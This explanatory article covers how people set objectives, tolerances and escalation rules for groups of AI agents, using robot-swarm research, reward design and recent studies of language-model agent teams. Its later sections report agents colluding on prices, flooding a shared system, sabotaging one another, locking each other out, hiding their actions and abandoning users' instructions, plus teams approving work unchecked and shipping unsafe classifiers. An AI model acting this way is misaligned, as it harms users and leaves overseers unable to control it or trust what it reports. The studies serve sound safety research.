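# How people set objectives, tolerances and escalation thresholds for groups of AI agents

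## What people decide before a group of AI agents starts work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and observing their results. A group is two or more agents working in one system, and it can act faster than any person could approve its steps. People therefore exercise much of their control in advance, by stating what the group is for, how good its work has to be, which deviations are acceptable, which tools the agents get, and which failures stop the work or bring in a person. Engineers faced versions of this problem long before language models existed, first with automatic machinery and then with swarms of robots, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

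### Agents, coordinators and swarms

Most agents that companies now use run on a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and computer code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the loop that makes such a system an agent. The system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A program that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The software around the model turns its output into actions and can also contain a checkpoint where the agent waits for approval. A firm can run one specification many times. Each running copy, called an instance, keeps its own record of its task and counts as a separate agent.

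A coordinator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. In some coding products, a coordinator splits a programming job and starts worker agents on the pieces. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in 2026 and found that customer service tends to be simpler. A router agent may pass a query, with the full original context, to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time.

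A swarm is a large group of similar agents or robots that coordinate mostly among themselves, without a leader directing each one. In robotics the word has a stricter sense. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of its subject, describes robots that follow local rules, reacting only to their own state, their surroundings and their neighbours. No robot stores a goal for the swarm as a whole. In one model in the survey, taken from research on animal groups, the only settings are the radii of three zones around each animal. An animal moves away from neighbours in the nearest zone, lines up with those in the middle one and moves towards those in the farthest. Depending on the radii and the starting positions, the same rule produces a loose swarm, a rotating ring or one of two kinds of parallel motion. An operator who wants the ring cannot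 order it directly, so somebody has to find radii that produce it.

A team of language-model agents with written roles is closer to the survey's other multi-robot systems, whose members have explicit goals, make plans and take different roles. A person can give an agent the instruction "check that the requester is the buyer". This is far easier than searching for a radius, though a sentence, unlike a radius, leaves room for interpretation. Written roles also don't make the whole group predictable. Reid and colleagues point out that once agents can affect one another, the system behaves in ways that can't be fully predicted from any single agent's design. The distinction between these teams and swarms may also fade with size. In his lecture slides *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling conjectures that large-scale systems look like swarms.

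### Before the start and during the run

Before a firm lets agents handle refund requests, someone writes the objective, which states the result the group should achieve, along with its priorities and constraints. The firm decides who is accountable for the overall result and, where the law requires human oversight, who will provide it. It sets acceptance criteria, the measurable standards the work must meet to count as good enough. It also sets tolerances, the amounts by which the result or method can differ from what was expected before the firm acts. For example, a refund that is two cents off might be within tolerance.

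The firm also chooses the agents' tools and sets hard limits on their use, which software or hardware enforces whatever the agents decide. For example, a payment system may reject any refund above a fixed sum. The firm also plans for failures, which may call for interruption or escalation. An interruption pauses or stops one agent, one part of the work or the whole group. Escalation passes a decision from an agent to a person, or to an agent with more authority. The escalation threshold is the value of a measured quantity, such as estimated risk or cost, above which this happens.

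People can make other decisions only after the agents start work. Monitors, which are often AI models, watch the agents and flag suspect cases, and human reviewers decide the cases that are escalated. Managers can rewrite an instruction, move agents to another task or stop them. They can also insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, to test whether monitors and reviewers catch them. Much of this depends on what the firm decided earlier. For example, the escalation threshold determines which cases reach reviewers, who can correct only those cases.

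OpenAI's largest published run involved both kinds of decision. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Beforehand, staff chose the problems, gave the agents a cached copy of the internet and the ability to run code, and divided them into groups whose members could message one another. They applied the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI uses in all evaluations of its most advanced models. They also gave separate groups different versions of the problem, so some agents tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth while others tried to disprove it.

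The staff then made many changes while the agents worked. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign of where to concentrate, so it moved agents there from other problems and included the new result in their prompts. It switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and built follow-up prompts from those insights.

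People addressed all of these interventions to whole groups, which makes sense given how many messages the agents exchanged. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first launch, and the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages while working on it, or eight to nine a second. Someone who read one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 900 working days to read them all. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars, so choosing the problem statement badly would be an expensive mistake.

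Runs of this size are still rare. OpenAI released another 372 mathematical results in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which is too little to run 10,000 agents on each. Reid and colleagues found that few organisations in ordinary business deliberately build systems of connected agents, and that coding is the main exception. People therefore have little experience with very large groups of language-model agents, and some of the best evidence on how people control large groups still comes from robots.

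### Why the early decisions gain weight

Kolling and colleagues borrow a notation from computer science to describe how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. If each robot works independently and needs separate attention, the effort is O(*n*), so doubling the robots doubles the work. If one command serves any number of robots, the effort is O(1). An operator can achieve this by drawing a search area on a map, provided that the robots avoid collisions by themselves. In the worst case, effort grows faster than *n* because the robots depend on one another and a person has to manage the dependencies, as when several robots push the same box.

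The effort of approving every step grows at least in proportion to the number of agents. A rule written in advance takes about as much effort for four agents as for four thousand, so more of the total control comes from such rules as the group grows. But according to the survey, operators with complicated tasks usually need to split a swarm. Their effort then grows at least in proportion to the number of sub-swarms, or faster if the sub-swarms interfere with each other. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they steered groups of agents towards different approaches. The number of agents one person can supervise also depends on how often each agent needs help.

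Reid and colleagues argue that a failure can spread through a group of AI agents faster than a person can step in, and that escalation procedures designed for the pace of human work become overloaded. They conclude that oversight has to shift towards operational guardrails and controls that scale. Their other reason is that instances of one specification share its flaws. Forty identical instances may all misread a rule in the same way at once, whereas forty clerks would misread it in various ways and some would ask about it. Once somebody notices the flaw, one corrected instruction reaches every instance.

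Intervening in a robot swarm can do harm, because a swarm needs time to settle after a command, and a second command that comes too soon can break a flock into pieces. Researchers call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone "neglect benevolence". In one target-searching experiment that Kolling and colleagues report, operators who issued commands frequently did worse than those who let the swarm adjust in between. Kolling describes another experiment, in which 32 people directed swarms that collected information from targets on a map. A simple autonomous swarm outscored them on open ground, but the operators adapted successfully on cluttered maps, where the guarantees of the automatic behaviours no longer held. Neither experiment involved language models, so the results may not apply to a team of refund agents. They do suggest that people add most where conditions differ from what the designers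 assumed, and that constant adjustment works less well than good settings.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The engineer Thomas Sheridan of MIT gave this kind of work its standard description. Under supervisory control, a person instructs a computer, which then runs a process by itself while the person watches the results and occasionally intervenes. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The first two come before operation, the next three happen during it, and learning feeds into the next plan. Sheridan doubted that any single model could cover all six, and compared the attempt to modelling "management".

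He also proposed a ten-point scale for how much a machine does without a person. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own proposal if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can then automate information gathering almost completely and leave the final action to a person. They argued that the choice matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

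Drone researchers draw a related distinction between management by consent, in which the automation assists an operator who makes the decision, and management by exception, in which the automation acts on predetermined criteria and the operator can only veto. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, cite a finding that operators perform better under management by exception. This approach depends heavily on the criteria, which someone has to write before the drones take off. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen therefore consider it essential to begin design with a concept of operations, a document that divides tasks between people and automation and sets out roles and procedures.

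Kolling and colleagues place swarms at level 7 or above and list three roles for the operator: recognising and mitigating the automation's shortcomings, contributing information it cannot get, and conveying changes of intent when the mission's goals change. Kolling later added debugging. Barca, in *A review of human swarm interaction*, adds that the operator can assume responsibility for decisions when the swarm undertakes high-risk tasks. An operator can fill these roles during the run only if someone has prepared for them beforehand. For example, a person who learns that the goal has changed needs both a way to tell the agents and the authority to do so.

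### The refund firm in numbers

The refund firm in this example and all its figures are invented. It receives 10,000 refund requests a day, averaging $60 each and totaling $600,000. Forty identical agent instances share the work equally, handling 250 requests each. An instance takes each request through five steps: intake (reading the request and finding the order), identity (checking that the requester is the buyer), policy (applying the firm's refund rules), fraud (looking for signs of deception) and payment (paying or refusing). The instances decide 2% of requests wrongly.

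That makes 200 wrong decisions a day. In some, the firm pays people who are owed nothing, and in others it turns away customers with a valid claim. If the wrong decisions also average $60, they involve $12,000 a day, though not all of that is a loss to the firm. Three reviewers can each decide 80 cases a day, so together they can handle 240, or 2.4% of the requests.

At level 5 of Sheridan's scale, a person approves every decision, which would take 125 reviewers. Approving every step would mean 50,000 approvals a day. At level 6, the three reviewers could look at 240 proposed decisions before the time to veto them ran out, and the other 9,760 would go through unseen. If the reviewers picked cases at random and recognised every error they saw, they would find about five of the day's 200 errors. At level 7 they would find the same five, but only after the money had left. Parasuraman, Sheridan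 and Wickens proposed treating steps differently, so the firm could automate everything up to payment and hold certain payments for a person, but it would have to specify which ones.

Time is just as short. In an eight-hour day, 80 cases allow six minutes each, and agents working around the clock decide about 42 more requests in those six minutes. Suppose the refund policy allows returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the count starts at the order or at delivery. All forty instances may well settle on the order date. Every customer who asked for a refund more than 30 days after ordering but within 30 days of delivery would then be refused, until someone noticed the pattern and rewrote the sentence.

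## Writing the objective

The refund firm wants its agents, as a group, to pay customers the money it owes them and pay nobody else. The firm can't give that goal to the group directly, because every prompt goes to a single agent, and engineers who train agents by trial and error reward each one separately. Someone has to work out which goals for single agents add up to the result the firm wants. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) described the general problem of choosing goals for a system's members so that each can realistically achieve its own and the whole system scores high on a given measure. They observed that economics, ecology and similar fields mostly work in the opposite direction, predicting what a system will do from the way its members behave.

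### From a group goal to local rules

The problem is especially hard in robot swarms, whose members react only to what is near them. A designer working by hand proposes a rule, tests it on simulated robots and changes it after watching what they do. According to *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, no general method for this exists. The available approaches either depend on restrictive assumptions or are laborious and error-prone, with results that other designers can't reproduce.

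Automatic design replaces the designer's guesses with a search. People write an objective function, a formula that scores each run, for example by counting the robots in a target area when time runs out. A program then generates candidate controllers, simulates a swarm with each one and searches for those that score higher. In the most studied form, the controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Even a simple network is hard for a person to read. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* describes one with 427 adjustable weights, for robots that coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings. Evolved networks also tend to do worse on real robots than in simulation. *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* gives one proposed explanation, that the search fits the networks too closely to the simulator.

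Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012), in *AutoMoDe*, gave the search less freedom. People first write small modules, which are either simple behaviours, such as moving towards a light, or conditions for switching between behaviours. The search then selects modules, links them and sets their numerical parameters to produce a probabilistic finite state machine. The robot carries out one behaviour at a time and, when a condition holds, switches to another with a certain probability. Because the search can only combine these modules, it has less opportunity to exploit quirks of the simulator. People can also read the resulting state machine.

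The first version of AutoMoDe, Vanilla, beat an evolved neural network on five tasks but did not beat human designers. Its developers blamed the search algorithm, which they then improved. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) presented the new version, the first automatic method shown to outperform a human designer, at least under specific experimental conditions. More recently, *GenSwarm* (2025) used language models to generate the code for groups of robots.

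*Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* distinguishes semi-automatic design, in which a person inspects the result, changes some settings and restarts the search, from fully automatic design, in which people still specify the mission but cannot intervene afterwards. Any omission in the formula for the objective then reaches the robots uncorrected. For example, if a designer wants a swarm to clear litter and counts the items carried into a collection area, robots could score very well by repeatedly carrying the same can out and back in.

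### Rewarding one agent for a group result

Agents can also learn their own rules by trial and error if someone rewards them. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) uses a team of planetary rovers to explain what a good reward needs. It has to be aligned, meaning that an agent that raises its own reward also raises the group's score. It also has to be sensitive, meaning that it depends mainly on the agent's own actions.

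A reward equal to the group score is perfectly aligned with the group's objective but insensitive to what each agent does. In a group of 100 agents, each may account for only 1% of the score, and an agent that does nothing may get a higher reward because the others did well. If the agents are rovers taking photographs, rewarding each one for its own photographs is sensitive to its actions but poorly aligned, because 100 photographs of the same rock earn as much as 100 of different rocks.

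The difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer developed, has both properties:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without agent i)

Here z is everything the agents did, G(z) is the group's score, and D_i is the reward for agent i. The reward is the group's score minus the score it would get with agent i's contribution removed. Agent i has no influence on the second term, so anything it does to raise its reward raises the group's score by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived.

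For example, suppose three rovers can visit site A, worth 10 points, site B, worth 6, or site C, worth 4. A second visit to the same site adds nothing. In round 1, rovers 1 and 2 both go to A and rover 3 goes to B, so the group scores 16. In round 2, rover 1 goes to C instead, but rover 3 gets lost and sees nothing, so the group scores 14. Rover 1 made a good move, because the group would have scored only 10 without the visit to C, but just one of three possible rewards reflects this.

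| Reward for rover 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group score | 16 | 14 |
| Value of its own sightings | 10 | 4 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 |

The group score penalizes rover 1 for rover 3's mistake. With three rovers, rover 1 could still learn the value of its own move after a few more rounds, but with hundreds of agents making random moves it would need far longer. The difference reward also contains some noise. Rover 2 stays at A, but its reward jumps from 0 to 10 because it is no longer a duplicate. Alignment is also guaranteed only when one agent changes its move at a time. If rovers 1 and 2 had both left A for C while rover 3 stayed at B, the score would have dropped from 16 to 10.

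Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, measured the effect with 168 simulated agents, each choosing one night a week to visit a bar. A night was worth most when six agents came and almost nothing when dozens did. In a typical run, the group's score in week 2,000 was about 13 when agents were given the difference reward and 6 when every agent was rewarded with the group score. It was only about 3 when the agents present on a night split its value equally, even though those shares add up to the group score. Agents rewarded with the group score eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given the difference reward.

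The group score, G, was highest when six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh. The bar had room for only 42 good visits a week, so putting all the extra agents on one night spoiled only that night. If the designers had cared about those 132 agents, they would have needed to account for them in G, because a difference reward leaves out whatever the group score leaves out.

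The calculation can also be difficult because someone has to estimate the score without each agent, though Yliniemi and colleagues note that a rough approximation often helps a great deal. Their simulated rovers did best with the difference reward even when they could sense only part of the terrain and two rovers might both get credit for viewing the same point from opposite sides. When an agent can't be removed, engineers replace its action with a default one. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that the choice of default can be problematic. For example, an agent that correctly pays a $60 refund adds value if the default is to refuse everyone, but none if the default is to pay everyone.

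Most firms that use language-model agents don't train them, but face the same problem when testing them. Each of the refund firm's forty instances makes about five wrong decisions a day. If the firm tries a new prompt on one instance and that instance's errors double to ten, the group's total rises from 200 to 205 and its error rate from 2% to 2.05%, a change nobody would notice in the group's figures.

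### Goals that collide

Designers can also let each agent pursue its own goal and set the rules for how the agents interact. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of trucks that bid for packages. Each truck's agent calculates what a delivery would cost, given the truck's position and planned route, and the lowest bidder gets the package. The owner can easily add or remove trucks and pursue different overall aims, such as a short average delivery time or low fuel use.

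This relies on the agents competing as the designer expected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes sellers that colluded instead. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each had the objective of maximizing its own profit. In this kind of market, undercutting should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Since high prices served the agents' objective and closing the private channel didn't prevent collusion, a firm that wants its agents to compete has to make that part of the objective and check the prices.

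Agents with separate goals can also crowd one another out. In one Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

The worst conflict arose when Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The instructions were ordinary, and any one instance could have followed its own if it had been working alone, but the three could not all succeed. At first, the instances did not know about one another. Over the four hours of a run, agents based on every model tested came to treat the others' work as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another, locked one another out and disguised their actions.

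Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and recorded how each conflict ended. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its runs one agent first won by force and only later reversed its actions. The same happened in some Mythos Preview runs.

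A truce may not give people what they wanted either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, even though the choice of language belonged to those users. The agents did better in many of the runs that ended in agreement, where they cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene.

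Anthropic built the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, but it deliberately made the goals incompatible, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur. Even so, they show that checking each objective separately isn't enough. Someone has to read the objectives together and look for two agents that need to change the same thing, or for targets that cannot both be met, such as a safety target and a cost target that conflict.

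### What a delegated task has to state

Agents with a common goal also need clear instructions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in 2025, describes a coordinator that plans a piece of research and starts other agents to search in parallel. At first the coordinator could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that each agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules about effort. Together with what the experiments on conflicting goals suggest, this gives six things that a delegated task should state:

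- What the result is for. An agent that receives the instruction "buy me new shoes" has to infer a size, a budget and a date, and it will infer them better if it knows about the wedding on Saturday.
- What the agent should hand back, and in what form.
- Where the task ends, including which tools and sources to use and which parts belong to other agents.
- How much effort to spend. Anthropic's early system sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The revised prompts called for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten agents for complex research.
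- Which goal takes priority when two of them conflict.
- When to stop and ask, for example because information is missing or another agent is changing the same file.

The output deserves particular care because it becomes another agent's input. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. They recommend structured handoffs, in which one agent passes another a form with fixed fields, and software can check that the form is complete.

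In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. If the chatbot writes an accurate sentence or two, the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions. It takes the traveller for an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to complete a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent has the chatbot ask the contractor.

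A form catches only the gaps that its designer foresaw, and an agent could still fill a field with a guess. The form also records the plan only as it stood when the agent filled it in. Dignum and Dignum describe a flight agent and a hotel agent working on the same trip. If the flight agent can find a seat only for the day after the planned return, the hotel agent has to add a night, perhaps at another hotel, and the traveller may need to approve the change. Good fields in the first handoff don't help here unless someone also tells the agents whom to inform when a date changes.

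### Stating intent or prescribing the method

An objective can prescribe every step, or it can state the result and leave the method open. Many armies teach the second approach, called mission command. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. This is useful when detailed orders would be out of date before anyone could carry them out. Yliniemi and colleagues make a similar argument for Mars rovers. Someone steering a rover by joystick might see a canyon six minutes too late, and nobody can program a response to every situation in advance, so it makes more sense to tell the rover what to look for.

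Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view about online research, where each finding affects what to look for next. They gave their agents heuristics, such as starting with broad searches and then narrowing them, rather than rigid rules. But they kept numerical limits on effort and added explicit guardrails.

Anthropic's 2026 study offers a rough comparison of the two approaches in a search for software security flaws. Independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose for themselves where to look found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. About half of those 266 flaws were outside the main directories that the independent agents had been told to search, and inside those directories the two groups used about as many tokens per flaw. Much of the benefit of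 letting agents choose therefore seems to have come from searching places that nobody had assigned. The assigned search was still useful, because the forum agents found only 12 of its 21 flaws.

More detail about how to organise the work doesn't necessarily help. In the same study, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams, prescribed the types of team for others, and in a third version appointed one agent as chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and says they need substantial human direction. Describing what makes a game enjoyable might have helped more than describing how to organise the agents.

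Mission command also relies on subordinates noticing one another's mistakes, but instances of one model tend to make the same choices, including the wrong ones. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. A single agent can also be inconsistent. Dignum and Dignum imagine an assistant that books sensible flights for a conference but, the next time, books the return for the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale.

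Detailed instructions work best when people already know the right steps, when customers should all get the same treatment, or when a mistake is hard to undo. When nobody can predict the steps but someone can check the result, it is better to state the intent. The refund firm should prescribe who qualifies for a refund and how payment works, but it can let an agent decide how to find the order of a customer who remembers only buying a blue kettle around Easter.

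### Two objectives for the refund agents

"Resolve refund requests quickly and keep customers satisfied" would be a poor objective for the firm. The fastest way to satisfy customers is to approve every request. If one request in ten is invalid, that would cost $60,000 a day, five times the $12,000 involved in the group's current wrong decisions. The objective also gives agents no guidance for when speed and accuracy conflict, and no reason to consult anyone.

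A better version could read:

> Pay every refund that our policy allows and refuse the others, giving the customer the reason. We want honest customers to trust us and dishonest ones to gain nothing. The 30-day period starts on the day of delivery. Put correct decisions first, then speed, then low computing costs. Find the order in whatever way works, using only our order and delivery records. Do not change those records or another agent's decision. Pass on the order number, delivery date, amount, decision and evidence, leaving any unknown field empty. Stop and ask if a field is still empty after ten searches, if two rules give different results, or if another agent is handling the same order.

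The third sentence removes the ambiguity that led all forty instances to count from the order date. Without the limit of ten searches, an agent that puts accuracy before speed might look for a missing order all day. The firm still has to decide how many wrong decisions it will accept, which requires a measurable standard. It also has to judge its agents by the priorities in the objective. If managers choose between prompts by counting the requests each one closes per hour, they will favour the agents that pay everyone, regardless of the written objective.

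## Deciding who is responsible for the whole result

The refund agents' objective applies to the whole group, but an agent that receives only part of a task may never look at the final result. Suppose the firm gives each of the five steps to a different agent. The intake agent mistakes the day a parcel left the warehouse for the delivery date, and the policy agent counts 30 days from the date on the form. The form is complete and the policy agent has applied the rule correctly, yet the firm refuses a customer with a valid claim. Unless the firm makes an agent responsible for the final decision, each agent can finish its own step without checking that decision.

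### How a group loses a constraint

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. These tasks were based on conduct that US federal agencies had acted against, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, programming agents built software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than a single agent on the same model, but worse on ethics.

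An AI judge scored the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7, using principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups on average. They also refused more requests, and refusals received the top score, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that answered the client. Human raters who didn't know where each proposal came from also judged the groups' work less ethical.

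The transcripts suggest how this happened. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics. A constraint that the manager agent left out of a subtask tended to disappear. When an agent objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Agents in the software teams had to approve one another's work, but they tended to do so after running the existing tests, without looking for conflicts with their own code.

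In one run, two agents in the same group worked towards opposite ends. The task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. A single agent ranked articles by this formula:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

In the group, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote the ranking code:

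score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The group's formula moves likely misinformation to the top of the list. In a run that Shen and colleagues chose as an illustration, misinformation made up 88% of the group's recommendations and 20% of the single agent's. The group's list scored 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. Neither of the two agents had seen the other's work. The average difference on the task was much smaller, about 14 percentage points.

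Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the ethics gap did not depend strongly on how the agents were arranged. It depended more on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size on the news task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

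### Nine agents and two incompatible targets

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. The AI team they studied had one project manager (a coordinator in the sense used here) and eight coders. The manager read the task, divided it into eight modules and gave one to each coder. It could read the shared files but not edit them, and the coders could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model.

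In the main task, the team built a classifier, a program that decides whether to treat or discharge each patient. It had 400 past patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested it on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and according to the task description, a missed case was fatal. The team's two targets were a sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases caught) of at least 95% and an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

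No classifier could meet both. Catching 95% of 28 cases means catching at least 27. Even if the classifier treated only those 27 and discharged the other 73, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

If we start from the budget instead, $1,000 per patient gives $100,000 for the 100 patients. Discharging all of them would cost $50,000. Each treatment adds $3,500, so the remaining $50,000 pays for 14 treatments. A perfect classifier that kept to the budget would therefore leave half the sepsis patients untreated.

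The researchers deliberately created this conflict and did not say which target came first, so the agents had to choose. The safety score was the classifier's sensitivity on the test patients. The team scored lower than a single agent on the same model, by about 59 points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The 59-point gap means the team's classifier missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in an average run.

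Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as their benchmark because it shows what the model chooses when it can see the whole problem. A hospital might reasonably choose differently, but nobody had asked for a cheaper, riskier classifier, and only the way the work was organised had changed.

Stronger models don't always make worse teams. On a second task, a news recommender much like the earlier one, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't use the results for one task to predict how its own team will behave on another.

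### Changes that did and didn't help

The researchers then changed the team in several ways. A group chat let all nine agents post messages, and the manager used it to tell everyone who was building what. Under peer review, a coder could not finish a module until a partner, a fellow coder or the manager approved it. In some versions, the reviewer was instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. In another variant, every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw. In another, coders had to escalate safety concerns to the manager, which decided what to do.

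None of these reliably closed the gap. On the sepsis task, the group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but not enough to rely on. Peer review, shared responsibility and mandatory escalation were ineffective.

Two other changes raised the safety score more. In one, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing the task and gave every coder a copy. In the other, the manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could edit any file. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over the unmodified team, across all five models.

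| Arrangement | Sepsis (points) | News recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the document and lead together was the most dependable choice. On the sepsis task, it brought the teams' scores back into the single-agent range, including in the worst tenth of runs. On the recommender, teams scored within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short. Using the lead alone was less predictable. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 79 points but had no effect on Opus 4.1's, and on the recommender its average gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

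In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an ethics lead filled the safety lead's role. It was outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the whole team. With Opus 4.1, which had a clear gap between the team and the single agent, adding the ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Combining the ethics lead with a safety document worked best.

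All of these models came from Anthropic, so the ranking may not hold for other developers' models. On the sepsis task, a higher safety score generally means treating more patients and exceeding the budget by more, so a firm that appoints a safety lead is putting safety ahead of the budget. The firm would do better to state its priority in the objective, and then use the lead to make sure the agents follow it.

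### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a crowd are less likely to help a stranger than people who are alone, partly because each can assume that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in staged emergencies in the 1960s. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected something similar in their teams, where a coder that had written a correct module might never run the whole classifier, or might see it miss patients and leave the problem to someone else.

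To check, they had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had done each of three things: tested the assembled classifier on real data, observed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than a single agent. They also used a mediation analysis, which asks how much of an effect disappears once the calculation accounts for some behaviour in between. Before any adjustment, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. Accounting for testing reduced the difference to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. The three behaviours therefore accounted for

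(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

of the single agent's advantage. They also accounted for 76% of the gain from appointing a safety lead, but only 6% of the gain from the safety document. The document didn't make agents test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious in its own module, which would explain why combining it with a lead worked better than either alone.

Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain the sepsis result well but the news recommender result poorly. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which could have been due to chance. Agents in the unmodified teams discovered harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so they had fewer opportunities to fix a problem or pass it on.

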